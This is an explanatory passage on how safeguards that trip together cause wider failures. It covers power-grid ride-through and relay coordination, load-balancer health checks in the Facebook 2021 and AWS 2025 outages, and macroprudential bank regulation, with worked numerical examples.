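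The panel did not assign legal responsibility. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* says Red Eléctrica denied wrongdoing after the panel published its findings.

### Rules for staying connected

Ride-through rules set how large a disturbance a device must tolerate, and for how long, before it may disconnect. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019. Data centres are only now getting similar rules. Texas has had ride-through requirements for large electricity users since 1 August 2026, according to Power Magazine.

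On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert for North America as a whole. It lists seven actions for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders, and working with owners to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. The actions are not mandatory, but companies had to report their progress by 3 August. An earlier NERC survey had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with these customers.

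On 16 July 2026, six days before the large loss in Virginia, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit binding standards for data centres and similar users. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that the order itself imposes nothing on data centres yet. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) scheduled a draft for August and a board vote for December. But these first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements, the rule most relevant to the July event. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

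The European expert panel recommended that Spain keep to the 420 kV limit, switch its reactors automatically and have generators control voltage wherever possible. It also called for grid operators to check protection settings after every unexpected trip and for small solar units to stay connected when voltage is high. These recommendations are voluntary, though Red Eléctrica has begun allowing renewable plants to control voltage.

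If every manufacturer builds equipment that only just meets a minimum requirement, that minimum becomes a new shared threshold, and a disturbance slightly beyond it could still disconnect everything at once. Spreading the thresholds above the minimum reduces this risk, but how well it works depends on how each trip changes the frequency or voltage that the other devices measure. In Germany, the first inverters to disconnect would lower the frequency, allowing the rest to stay connected. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage and moved the remaining generators closer to their thresholds. A wider spread might have slowed or stopped that cascade, but the early trips would still have made the problem worse. In Spain, generators also had to help lower the voltage while they stayed connected.

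Devices that disconnect together can cause a second problem when they reconnect. If several gigawatts of data-centre demand came back at once, the grid could suddenly be short of power. NERC therefore wants grid operators and large customers to agree in advance on how quickly the customers may reconnect.

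## How do engineers make the nearest safeguard act first?

When a toaster short-circuits, the fuse for that kitchen circuit should blow while the rest of the house and the street keep their power. The same surge of current also flows through the main fuse and the cables outside, so a safeguard further away could act first and disconnect far more than the toaster. Engineers therefore give neighbouring devices different settings, so that the one nearest the fault acts first and those further away act only if it fails. This is called selectivity. German solar inverters, by contrast, had the same setting, so they were likely to trip together.

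### From the fuse box to the substation

A fuse is a piece of metal that melts when too much current heats it. The heat grows with the square of the current and with how long it flows, so a small fuse melts before a large one carrying the same current. When two fuses are in a row, the smaller generally melts first if the larger has more than twice its current rating, according to Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults*. A 100-amp main fuse should therefore survive while a 32-amp circuit fuse melts.

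Closer to the substation, relays and circuit breakers replace fuses. Engineers can set a relay to trip above a chosen current, after a chosen delay, or on some combination of the two.

Engineers can rarely use the size of a fault current alone to decide which of two neighbouring relays should trip. In one of Schneider Electric's examples, faults a few metres apart, on either side of a breaker, differ in current by about 0.1%. Using current works better if a transformer lies between the relays, because it limits the current that a fault beyond it can draw. In the same example, a fault beyond the transformer draws about 2,200 amps and a fault just before it draws at least 5,250. A relay set to trip above 2,860 amps can act instantly on the nearer fault and leave the further one to another relay.

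Delay alone always gives the right order, but it makes the worst faults last longest. Another of Schneider Electric's examples has four relays in a row, with delays of 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds. The relay nearest the power source has the longest delay because it has to wait for the other three. A fault there can draw 6,000 amps, compared with 1,200 at the far end. Heat rises with the square of the current, so five times the current for three times as long produces 75 times as much heat in each metre of the same wire, ignoring the time the breakers take to open.

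### A delay that shrinks as the current grows

Most relays of this kind avoid the worst of that problem by tripping sooner when the current is larger. The rule that suits most cases is the standard inverse curve from IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009), an international standard:

*t* = TMS × 0.14 / ((*I* / *I*s)^0.02 − 1)

Here *t* is the delay in seconds before the relay signals its breaker to open, and *I* is the current. *I*s is the setting current, which *I* must exceed for the relay to trip. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales every delay. The constants 0.14 and 0.02 determine the curve's shape.

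Suppose a fault draws 2,000 amps through two relays. The downstream relay, nearer the fault, has a setting current of 200 amps and a TMS of 0.1. The current is ten times its setting, and 10^0.02 is 1.0471, so its delay is 0.1 × 0.14 / 0.0471, or about 0.30 seconds. The upstream relay has a setting current of 400 amps and a TMS of 0.15. The current is only five times its setting, so its delay is about 0.64 seconds. The downstream relay therefore acts 0.34 seconds earlier, a difference called the grading margin.

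During that time, the downstream breaker must open and interrupt the current, which might take 0.10 seconds. The margin must also cover errors in the relays' timing and in the devices that measure the current. For modern relays, Schneider Electric's method allows 20% of the downstream delay for these errors, which is 0.06 seconds here. It adds 0.02 seconds for overshoot, the time a relay may keep operating after the current has stopped, and 0.03 seconds for safety. The total is 0.21 seconds. Older electromechanical relays need a longer margin, partly because some contain a metal disc that keeps turning briefly after the current stops.

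The same settings give different margins at other currents:

| Fault current (amps) | Downstream delay (seconds) | Upstream delay | Margin | Needed with modern relays | Needed with electromechanical relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

At 4,000 amps, two electromechanical relays might both trip, which would cut off customers whose part of the network had no fault and make the fault harder to find. Engineers therefore check the relays' timing at the largest possible fault current first, then at smaller ones. Many use a fixed margin between the relays' trip times, typically 0.3 seconds for modern relays and 0.4 seconds for electromechanical ones.

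If the downstream relay fails, the head start prolongs the 2,000-amp fault until the upstream relay trips. This nearly doubles the heat, counting the breaker's 0.10 seconds. On high-voltage lines even a short wait can be unacceptable, because a long fault can throw generators out of step with one another. In *Line Protection*, Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010) assume that relays and breakers on such a line must clear a fault within six cycles of the alternating current, or a tenth of a second on the American grid.

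### Comparing both ends of a line

Relays at the two ends of a line can meet that limit by exchanging measurements. If 600 amps enter at one end and 600 leave at the other, any fault must be somewhere else. If 5,000 amps flow in at one end and 3,000 flow in at the other, 8,000 amps are flowing into a fault on the line. This method, called current differential protection, needs no grading margin because a fault outside the line doesn't create a difference between the current entering and the current leaving.

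Relays at the two ends of a line can also exchange a yes-or-no signal. Each relay detects whether a fault is in the direction of the line or behind the relay. If both detect it in the direction of the line, it must be between them. In a permissive scheme, a relay that detects a fault in the direction of the line trips quickly only if a signal from the far end confirms that the other relay does too. In a blocking scheme, it trips unless the relay at the far end detects the fault behind itself and sends a signal to block the trip.

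When communication fails, the permissive scheme may leave a real fault connected, although Schweitzer and colleagues assume that the relays can still clear about 45% of faults quickly without a signal. The blocking scheme still clears faults on its own line but may also disconnect a healthy line because of a fault elsewhere.

### Dependability against security

Engineers call a safeguard dependable if it acts whenever it should, and secure if it doesn't act when it shouldn't. Adding a second relay usually improves one of these and worsens the other. Suppose a relay misses 1% of the faults it should clear and trips falsely in 1% of the disturbances it should ignore. If either of two independent relays can trip the line, the pair misses only 0.01% of faults but trips falsely in about 2% of disturbances. If the line trips only when both relays operate, the pair misses about 2% of faults but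 trips falsely in only 0.01% of disturbances.

Two-out-of-three voting improves both. The line trips only if at least two relays call for it, so a false trip requires two or three relays to be wrong together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Suppose a breaker trips only when at least two of three relays signal a fault, and each relay has a 1% chance of signaling a false trip and a 1% chance of missing a real fault. If the relays' errors are independent, the group has about a 0.03% chance of each kind of error. But if an engineer copies one wrong setting into all three relays and it causes all their false trips, the group trips falsely 1% of the time, as often as a single relay. Even if the copied setting causes only a tenth of each relay's false trips, the group trips falsely about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as with independent errors.

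Schweitzer and colleagues made a more detailed comparison by adding up the ways that relays, breakers, batteries, wiring and communications could fail on one line:

| Scheme | Chance of failing to clear a fault in time | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissive scheme | 0.26% | 43 years |
| Basic blocking scheme | 0.21% | 21 years |
| Two full permissive systems, either can trip | 0.017% | 37 years |
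| Two-out-of-three vote, nothing shared | 0.016% | 1,100 years |
| The same vote, allowing for common errors in settings, design or hardware | 0.12% | 510 years |
| Two-out-of-three vote, with two systems sharing a power supply, communications and measuring devices | 0.15% | 98 years |

When three systems vote on whether to trip, shared errors make a missed fault seven times more likely, and shared equipment removes most of the vote's advantage in avoiding false trips. Where systems share errors, careful testing and review of settings cut the chance of a missed fault from 0.12% to about 0.03%. But replacing two systems with a vote among three hardly changes that chance if all of them contain the same error.

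These figures are better for comparing schemes than for predicting failures. The relay failure rates come from field records, but many other inputs, including the rate of common errors, are estimates. Schweitzer and colleagues work for a relay manufacturer, which is relevant to their finding that buying the two systems from different manufacturers brings little benefit and slightly more false trips. Much of that result follows from their assumption that engineers make more mistakes when they have to learn two products. The Texas grid operator's guidelines, however, generally advise against two identical systems, because one design flaw could disable both.

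The evidence better supports their emphasis on settings. They cite a study of one utility in which 79 of more than 1,400 relay operations over 18 months were incorrect. Wrong settings and other human errors caused 45% of the incorrect operations, while relay failures caused 4.5%. False trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. If engineers use the same wrong data to set two relays, buying them from different manufacturers won't correct the mistake.

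That ratio partly reflects engineers' traditional preference for dependability. A grid with spare lines can easily lose a healthy one, while a persistent fault can destroy equipment. That preference makes less sense when the grid is heavily loaded and each false trip may overload the next line. *Practical Implementation of a Security-Dependability Adaptive Voting Scheme Using Decision Trees* tests a compromise. When measurements indicate that the grid is stressed, relays vote on whether to trip, and otherwise they operate normally. The scheme worked in both hardware and software, but it helps only if it recognises stress in time. It also needs a communication network, and Hauer and Dagle warned in 1999 that attackers might target networks that change relay settings remotely.

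### Disconnecting customers in stages

Selectivity confines a fault to a small area, but a shortage of generation affects every part of a connected grid. Engineers handle such a shortage with under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects groups of customers as the frequency falls. They plan these trips together to protect the customers who stay connected, not the ones who lose power.

The north-eastern edition of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, which the US energy regulator approved in 2020, sets these stages for larger power companies outside Quebec. Normal frequency is 60 hertz:

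| Stage | Frequency threshold (hertz) | Total time to disconnect (seconds) | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 0.3 | about 7% |
| 2 | 59.3 | 0.3 | about 7% |
| 3 | 59.1 | 0.3 | about 7% |
| 4 | 58.9 | 0.3 | about 7% |
| 5 | 59.5 | 10 | 2% to 3% |

Suppose an area with no reserve suddenly loses generators that were supplying 10% of its demand. When the frequency reaches 59.5 hertz, the first stage cuts demand by 7%, which leaves a shortage of 3%, so the frequency keeps falling, but more slowly. At 59.3 hertz the second stage cuts another 7%, which turns the shortage into a small surplus, and the frequency recovers without the third stage. Each trip pushes the frequency away from the next threshold, so the sequence stops once enough demand has been cut. The slow fifth stage helps if the frequency settles just below 59.5 hertz without reaching the next threshold.

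Generators could undo the effect of load shedding by tripping too early, as some did in New York in 2003. The standard therefore requires them to stay connected at frequencies low enough for load shedding to work first. If an older plant can't do so, its owner must arrange for extra customers to lose power at about the frequency where the plant trips, enough to match its usual output.

Engineers also need to protect the relays against false readings. When a neighbourhood loses its supply, its electric motors keep turning for a moment and generate a voltage whose frequency falls as they slow down. This falling frequency could trip a relay even when the grid as a whole has enough power. Engineers can prevent that by blocking the trip when the voltage is unusually low.

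Load shedding can also push voltage too high, as it did in Spain. NERC's continent-wide standard, PRC-006-5, therefore requires grid owners to switch voltage-controlling equipment automatically if the load-shedding plan calls for it.

### What selectivity depends on

Grading is easiest on a network that branches out from one source, because it is clear which relay is upstream. On a ring, current can reach a fault from either side, so the upstream relay for one fault may be downstream for another. This leaves engineers no single order for deciding which relay should wait. They therefore use relays that react to current in only one direction, and grade the clockwise relays as one sequence and the anticlockwise relays as another.

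Engineers also need data on the devices they are coordinating and the network around them. Schneider Electric's list of data for a setting study includes the largest and smallest fault currents, the normal load, the starting current of motors, and the type of every protective device. When devices have different owners, somebody has to collect this information. Nobody had matched the Virginia data centres' dip counters to the power line's reclosing sequence. After the Spanish blackout, Red Eléctrica reported that it lacked the information to assess load shedding on the local networks.

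Even complete data can't identify the nearest safeguard if the fault has no location. A short circuit occurs at a particular point on a line, and relays can estimate its distance or direction. The Spanish blackout had many interacting causes, according to ENTSO-E (2026), and opening one breaker would not have isolated them. A falling share price has no location either, so there is no nearest stop-loss order that should act while the others wait.

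Finally, one body has to check that all the settings work together. For load shedding in North America, NERC assigns this to regional planning coordinators. They must design a programme that can handle a loss of generation equal to 25% of demand, and simulate it at least every five years. The simulations must include generators' trip settings that could interfere with the programme. The coordinators also keep a database of the settings and share it with neighbouring coordinators on request. If part of the grid separates and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, they have a year to assess how well the programme worked.

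Such a body can still miss problems that its simulations leave out. Hauer and Dagle point out that the quality of relay coordination depends on the planners' models and foresight, and that operators sometimes run large grids in ways nobody expected when choosing the settings.

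## What happens when software health checks fail together?

Power grids need coordinating bodies partly because their equipment has many owners. But safeguards can take a large website offline even when one company chooses every setting. The site runs on many servers, and a program called a load balancer divides incoming requests among them. Every few seconds it sends each server a health check, which is a small test request. If a server fails several checks in a row, the load balancer stops sending it requests, and other software may replace it.

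Some systems rely on "heartbeats", regular signals from the servers themselves. Netflix's Eureka, a program that lists the servers available to do a job, is meant to receive a heartbeat from each server every 30 seconds. It removes a server from the list after 90 seconds without one, according to O'Reilly's *Refreshing the registry*.

A health check can test whether a server responds at all, whether its own software works, or whether it can reach other services it depends on, such as a database. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, calls the last a dependency check. A dependency check catches more faults, but if a hundred servers share a database, one slow database can make all hundred fail the check.

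Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* describes an application that repeatedly went offline when its health checks failed together. Heavy traffic slowed its database, the health checks timed out, and the load balancer removed the servers. With no requests, the database recovered, the checks passed and traffic returned, which overloaded the database again. Each cycle took less than 15 minutes, so the alarm, which was set to call staff after 15 minutes offline, never went off. AWS's *Failure management* advises checking only the dependencies a service can't work without. That might not have helped here, since the application presumably needed its database.

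A software circuit breaker protects the program that makes a request. Suppose a shop's checkout page calls a payment service that has become very slow. Waiting requests pile up until the checkout page fails too. A circuit breaker counts the failed calls and, after perhaps five in ten seconds, rejects further calls immediately, which also gives the payment service time to recover. Half a minute later it lets a trial call through, and it resumes normal service if the call succeeds. A circuit breaker usually turns work away instead of moving it to other servers as a health check does, so it is less likely to overload anything else. It loses that advantage if the shop sends the rejected calls to a backup service that can't handle them.

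### Ten servers and a faulty check

Suppose ten servers each run at 70% of capacity, and a faulty check removes three that work perfectly well. The other seven have to carry the same traffic:

| Servers in use | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70% |
| 7 | 100% |
| 6 | 117% |
| 5 | 140% |
| 4 | 175% |

When a server runs at 100% of capacity, requests begin to queue, including the health checks, and the server fails any check it answers too late. The load balancer then removes that server and overloads the other six. The first three removals were common-mode triggering, but the later ones are a cascade, because each removal shifts work onto the remaining servers, much as current shifts onto other power lines when one trips.

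The load on each remaining server is the normal load divided by the fraction of servers still in use. A site with a normal load of 70% can therefore lose at most 30% of its servers before the rest are full, while a site at 50% can lose half.

### Facebook's name servers

On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers ran a routine maintenance command intended to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network between the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing program should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day.

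A safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use, are in facilities smaller than its data centres. Each name server advertises to the rest of the internet that traffic can reach it, and withdraws the advertisement if it loses contact with the data centres. When one facility has a bad connection, this sends users to another. But every facility had lost contact, so all the name servers withdrew their advertisements. They were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the outage to someone having "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

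This was common-mode triggering, since keeping half the name servers up would not have stopped the rest from withdrawing. The withdrawals also didn't start the outage, because a name server that stayed reachable could only have directed users to services that were already cut off. They probably did more harm by slowing the repair, since many of the tools engineers normally use to investigate outages relied on the name servers. But the engineers had also lost both their normal and backup network access to the data centres, so they had to go there in person and get through strict physical security. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours, and Facebook doesn't estimate how much of that time the withdrawals added.

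### The AWS outage of October 2025

Health checks did more direct damage at AWS on 20 October 2025. The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when a software fault deleted the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services in Northern Virginia depend on. Engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Servers already running kept working, but AWS couldn't reliably start new ones for several more hours. When it could, a backlog delayed their network settings, so many started without a working connection.

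The health-check system put some of these new servers into service before their settings arrived. As a result, some checks failed although the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The same equipment failed one check and passed the next, so it kept dropping out of service and returning. This activity overloaded the health-check system and delayed further checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to an availability zone (a group of data centres within the region). Applications without enough capacity in their other zones had connection errors.

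AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back into service and stopped the extra errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. Service had improved without anyone repairing the equipment that failover had removed, which is unusually good evidence that the safeguard was at fault. AWS doesn't say how much capacity the failovers removed, so how much they contributed to the wider outage is unclear.

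Automatic replacement also did damage. Failed health checks led software to shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. AWS was still having trouble starting replacements, so it had to hold back less urgent work. Redshift, a data-analysis service, tried to replace machines whose login credentials had expired, and some customers couldn't use their databases until the early hours of 21 October. A load balancer can quickly bring back a server it wrongly removed, but a server that has been shut down needs a replacement, which may not be available in a crisis.

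AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover.

### When mass failure counts against the check

If one server in ten fails its health check, that server is probably broken, but if several fail together, the failures more likely share a cause. Suppose each server has a 0.1% chance of breaking in a given hour, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of the ten break in the same hour is about 120 × 0.001³, or roughly one in eight million. If a fault in the health check itself makes three servers fail together once in 10,000 hours, that fault is about 800 times as likely to be the cause.

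Several systems therefore ignore or slow down their own health checks when too many servers fail. Envoy, a widely used load balancer, sends traffic to all servers, regardless of their health check results, when the percentage available drops below a panic threshold (50% by default), according to Envoy's *Panic threshold*.

In the ten-server example, a 50% threshold does nothing when the faulty check removes three servers, because 70% are still available. The other seven become overloaded and start to fail. Envoy spreads the traffic over all ten again only when fewer than five are left, after the load on each has reached 140%. This brings the load back to 70% if all ten still work. A 75% threshold would have done this as soon as the first three dropped out, before any server was overloaded. To prevent overload, the threshold should be at least as high as the normal load, so the 50% default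 suits only servers that normally run at half capacity or less.

Envoy can also send traffic to a backup group. If half the main servers are healthy and the backup group is fully healthy, it sends 70% of the traffic to the main group and 30% to the backup. In the example, each of the five remaining servers would run at 98% instead of 140%. Envoy does not apply the panic threshold as long as the two groups together have enough healthy servers.

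Eureka reacts much sooner. It stops removing servers when it receives fewer than 85% of the expected heartbeats in a minute, according to DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation*. Ten servers should send 20 heartbeats a minute, so the threshold is 17. If one server goes silent, 18 heartbeats arrive and Eureka removes that server as usual. If two go silent, only 16 arrive, and Eureka keeps every server on its list until enough heartbeats return, as the programming site Baeldung explains. Both sites describe this "self-preservation" mode as on by default.

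When many machines look unhealthy at once, Kubernetes, which runs programs across them, mostly slows down the removal of programs instead of stopping it. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the default is to wait five minutes after losing contact with a machine before removing its programs so that they can run elsewhere. Kubernetes normally removes programs from at most one machine every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the machines in a zone look unhealthy, the rate drops to one every 100 seconds, or to zero in clusters of 50 machines or fewer. With 110 unhealthy machines in a zone of 200, clearing them all would take about three hours instead of 18 minutes, which gives staff time to find a faulty connection.

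If every machine in one zone looks unhealthy, Kubernetes returns to evicting work at the normal rate, because it can move that work to other zones. If every machine in every zone looks unhealthy, it treats this as a failure of its own connection and evicts nothing.

AWS's load balancers wait longest. By default, they ignore the checks only when no healthy server is left, though AWS lets customers choose a higher threshold. It calls this "failing open". Applied to the ten servers, the defaults differ widely:

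| System | Default condition for overriding the checks | Servers still passing when the override begins |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Under 85% of expected heartbeats | 8 |
| Envoy | Under 50% of servers available | 4 |
| Kubernetes | At least 55% of a zone unhealthy | 4, if the ten are one zone of a small cluster |
| AWS load balancers | No healthy server | 0 |

These rules require a count of failing servers. Each of Facebook's name servers checked only its own connection, which was not enough to distinguish a local fault from a global one.

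### Keeping broken servers in use

A mass failure suggests a shared cause, but that cause may not be a faulty health check. A bad software update can break every server at once, in which case the checks are correct. Overriding them trades some dependability for security, in the engineers' sense, because it prevents false removals but leaves some broken servers in service.

Sending requests to broken servers can save part of the service even when the health checks are right. Suppose six of the ten servers really are broken. Envoy sends requests to all ten, so about 60% fail. Without the override, the four working servers would get 175% of the load they can handle and might all collapse.

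This reasoning assumes that a failed request does little harm. If the broken servers make mistakes, such as charging customers twice, it may be better to turn everyone away. Envoy has a setting that stops sending traffic to any server during a panic. Its documentation suggests this setting for services that tend to fail completely or not at all, since it also takes load off servers that are about to fail.

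A sensitive threshold can also stop Eureka from removing a single dead server. Five servers together send Eureka ten heartbeats a minute. If one crashes, only eight arrive, which is below the threshold of 8.5, so Eureka keeps the crashed server on its list and other programs keep trying to use it. A circuit breaker in each program can limit the harm by stopping calls to the dead server after a few failures.

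Amazon itself fails open with some caution, according to *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*, Cui's summary of advice by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek. An override also has to detect the failure it is meant for. AWS's customer support site was supposed to bypass an account-information system if requests to that system failed. During the 2025 outage, the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

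### Why servers restart a few at a time

Once the fault is fixed, bringing everything back at once can cause another failure. In 2021, power use at individual Facebook data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and the company's engineers worried that a sudden return could endanger everything from the electrical equipment to the caches, which keep copies of frequently used data. They had rehearsed large shutdowns in "storm" drills, but never the loss of the whole backbone. They increased the load gradually and had no further major failures.

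AWS had more trouble in 2025, when its DynamoDB database went down. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs a current lease, a temporary record of control, for each server before it can start anything new there. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries added to the queue.

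Such a system can get stuck if expired requests stay in the queue. Suppose 100,000 servers request a lease at once, the manager handles 100 requests a second in order, and each request expires after 300 seconds. The manager completes 30,000 in time. Working through the 70,000 that expired takes another 700 seconds, and any retries waiting behind them expire too, so the manager runs at full capacity without completing any more requests in time.

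AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database recovered, engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines in the management system. The restarts cleared the machines' queues, and by 5:28 the system had renewed every lease. AWS has since said it will test this recovery process and will limit new work in a related system based on how much work is already waiting.

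Programs can avoid some of these surges by waiting a random time before they reconnect. If 6,000 programs lose their connection together and each tries again after exactly 60 seconds, all the requests arrive at once. If each picks a random delay between 60 and 120 seconds, about 100 arrive each second. Circuit breakers need similar variation. If thousands open together and wait the same time, their trial calls can overwhelm a service that has just recovered.

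## Should a risk control be judged by its effect on one firm or on the whole system?

A company that runs a website can make its load balancer ignore failed health checks when too many servers fail at once. It owns all the servers, so it gains by sparing the healthy ones extra work. A bank doesn't own its competitors, so it has no such reason to hold back sales that hurt them. A regulator can consider all the banks together, but before the 2008 crisis most bank rules dealt with each bank separately.

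Crockett (2000) defined two approaches to financial regulation in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech to bank supervisors. Microprudential regulation aims to keep individual institutions from failing, mainly to protect their depositors. Macroprudential regulation aims to limit the damage to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble.

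### One bank in trouble, or all of them

*A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation* (Hanson, Kashyap and Stein, 2011) illustrates the microprudential approach with a bank that has assets of 100 and capital of 6. There is a 99.5% chance that the assets will lose no more than 6% of their value in a quarter, so the bank has about a 0.5% chance of failing before its supervisor checks again. If the bank loses 2, its capital falls to 4 and its assets fall to 98. It can restore its capital to 6% of assets either by raising 2 from investors or by cutting its assets to 66.67. That cut would be about 31, nearly sixteen times the loss.

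A microprudential supervisor doesn't mind which option the bank chooses, because both bring its risk of failure back to 0.5%. This indifference is sensible if the bank made bad loans that its competitors avoided, since they can buy its assets and take over its customers. But if every bank has lost 2 and they all try to shed 31 in assets, they will have trouble finding buyers.

Crockett compares the financial system to a portfolio of securities, and *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003) makes the same comparison. A portfolio's owner cares about its total value, and so about whether the securities are likely to fall together. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about one in 9,000. If the banks are so alike that one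 fails only when all do, the chance that all ten fail is one in a hundred. A supervisor who looks at one bank at a time would rate the two systems equally safe.

The independent banks also have a failure in more years, almost one in ten, though usually only one bank fails. Crockett uses this kind of contrast to argue against the microprudential maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". Preventing every failure protects badly run banks for little benefit. It is also unclear from the maxim how all the banks can stay sound at once if each does so by selling what the others own.

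### The cost that a seller ignores

Suppose fifty banks each hold $2 billion of the same bonds. One of them has to raise its capital ratio. It can issue new shares, at a cost of $10 million, or sell $1 billion of the bonds, which lowers their price by 0.2%. By selling, it receives about $1 million less than the bonds were worth before, and the $1 billion it keeps loses another $2 million. The bank therefore chooses to sell, at a total cost of about $3 million.

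The other 49 banks lose far more:

loss to others = price fall per $1 billion sold × billions sold × what the others hold = 0.2% × 1 × $98 billion = $196 million

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) criticize the Basel II bank rules in *An Academic Response to Basel II* and call the effect of such sales on other banks a "pure externality". They doubt that telling banks about this effect would change much, since a bank has no reason to give up profit for its competitors unless it has to pay for the harm.

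The $196 million overstates the harm to society, though. The banks may recover this paper loss, and whoever bought the bonds got them cheaply. The price fall does lasting harm when it pushes other banks over their own limits, forcing them to sell too or reducing how much they can borrow against their bonds. It can also make loans more expensive. As Hanson and colleagues explain, if a bank can buy distressed securities that offer a 20% return, it will want about as much from a new business loan.

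Banks could avoid forced sales by raising capital after a loss, but shareholders often resist. If a bank owes 100 and its assets are worth 95, investors who put in 5 allow the lenders to be repaid in full but end up with worthless shares. Banks could also hold more capital before a crisis, but Hanson and colleagues argue that they tend to hold too little because short-term debt is cheaper. Each bank's borrowing makes future forced sales more likely, and so lowers what other banks could get for the same assets in a crisis.

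### When a careful lender causes a run

One bank's caution can harm another even if nobody sells anything. *Financial Regulation in a System Context* (Morris and Shin, 2008) describes a bank that loses money on some of its loans and prudently reduces its lending, including its loans to a second bank. The second bank's assets are as good as before, but it has lost its funding. If it can't replace the money, it has to sell assets or call in loans, just as it would in a run by depositors.

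They argue that something like this happened to Bear Stearns. According to the chairman of the SEC, its capital was still above the Basel II standard when it collapsed. Its lenders protected themselves by withdrawing their funding, and its customers' money was safe too. From a microprudential point of view, the rules had largely worked.

A thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers, which Morris and Shin analyse, shows how easily such a run can start. Each investor has put $10 into a firm. Investors who withdraw today get their $10 back. Those who stay get $11 if at least two thirds of the investors stay, and nothing otherwise. Everyone would be better off if everyone stayed, and Summers thought that outcome fairly robust.

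Morris and Shin predict a run instead. Suppose an investor has no idea how many others will stay and considers every proportion equally likely. The chance that at least two thirds stay is then one in three, so staying is worth a third of $11, or $3.67, on average, and the investor takes the $10. On this reasoning, investors stay only if the firm can survive even if fewer than one eleventh of them do.

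Cash reserves make a run less likely because a borrower with more cash can survive more withdrawals, and a lender with more cash suffers less if it keeps lending and the borrower fails, so it is slower to withdraw. Morris and Shin therefore want rules on liquid assets such as cash, as well as on capital. They also favour a simple limit on total borrowing, because withdrawing a loan to a sound bank can be dangerous even when the loan looks very safe.

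### Does sharing a rule make markets fragile?

The economist Avinash Persaud warned about banks' shared risk limits in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000). *Liquidity Black Holes* (Persaud, 2002) argues that a market's liquidity depends on the diversity of its traders. Two traders can trade without moving the price if one always wants to buy when the other wants to sell, but if 10,000 traders all want to sell at once, the price has to fall a long way before any of them becomes a buyer. Persaud advised regulators that "high standards are good; common standards are bad".

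Persaud (2003), in an article also called *Liquidity Black Holes*, tested this on ten futures markets. Persaud judged currencies to be the least diverse market, because a few large banks with similar risk systems did most of the trading, and government bonds to be the most diverse. The test asked whether traders tended to sell in the week after a price fall, which makes the fall worse, or to buy. The results are t-statistics, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Positive values mean that traders sold after a fall:

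| Average for | 1992/93 to January 1997 | January 1997 to June 1999 | June 1999 to June 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five currencies against the dollar | 3.95 | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| US share indexes | −2.69 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| US government bonds | 0.19 | −2.28 | −1.03 |

The currency result is consistent, with 14 of the 15 individual values above 2. The bond result is weaker than Persaud suggests, because only two of nine values are below −2. The test also doesn't show why traders sold. Many currency traders follow trends by choice, and they would produce the same pattern without any risk limits.

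Persaud warned that bond markets were becoming less diverse, partly because regulators wanted insurers to adopt the banks' risk systems. His article came out in April 2003, two months before Japanese banks' value-at-risk (VaR) limits added to the sell-off in government bonds. The sell-off supports his warning, but it also shows that a market can be in danger even when the class of markets it belongs to looks diverse.

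If the problem is that banks act alike, publishing more information can make it worse. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues favour banks reporting their positions to the regulator, which can then set better capital requirements or lend money early in a crisis. They are warier of the regulator publishing the totals. Banks would understand the market better, which might prevent some crises, but they would also be more likely to react in the same way when a crisis came.

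### Changing the trigger

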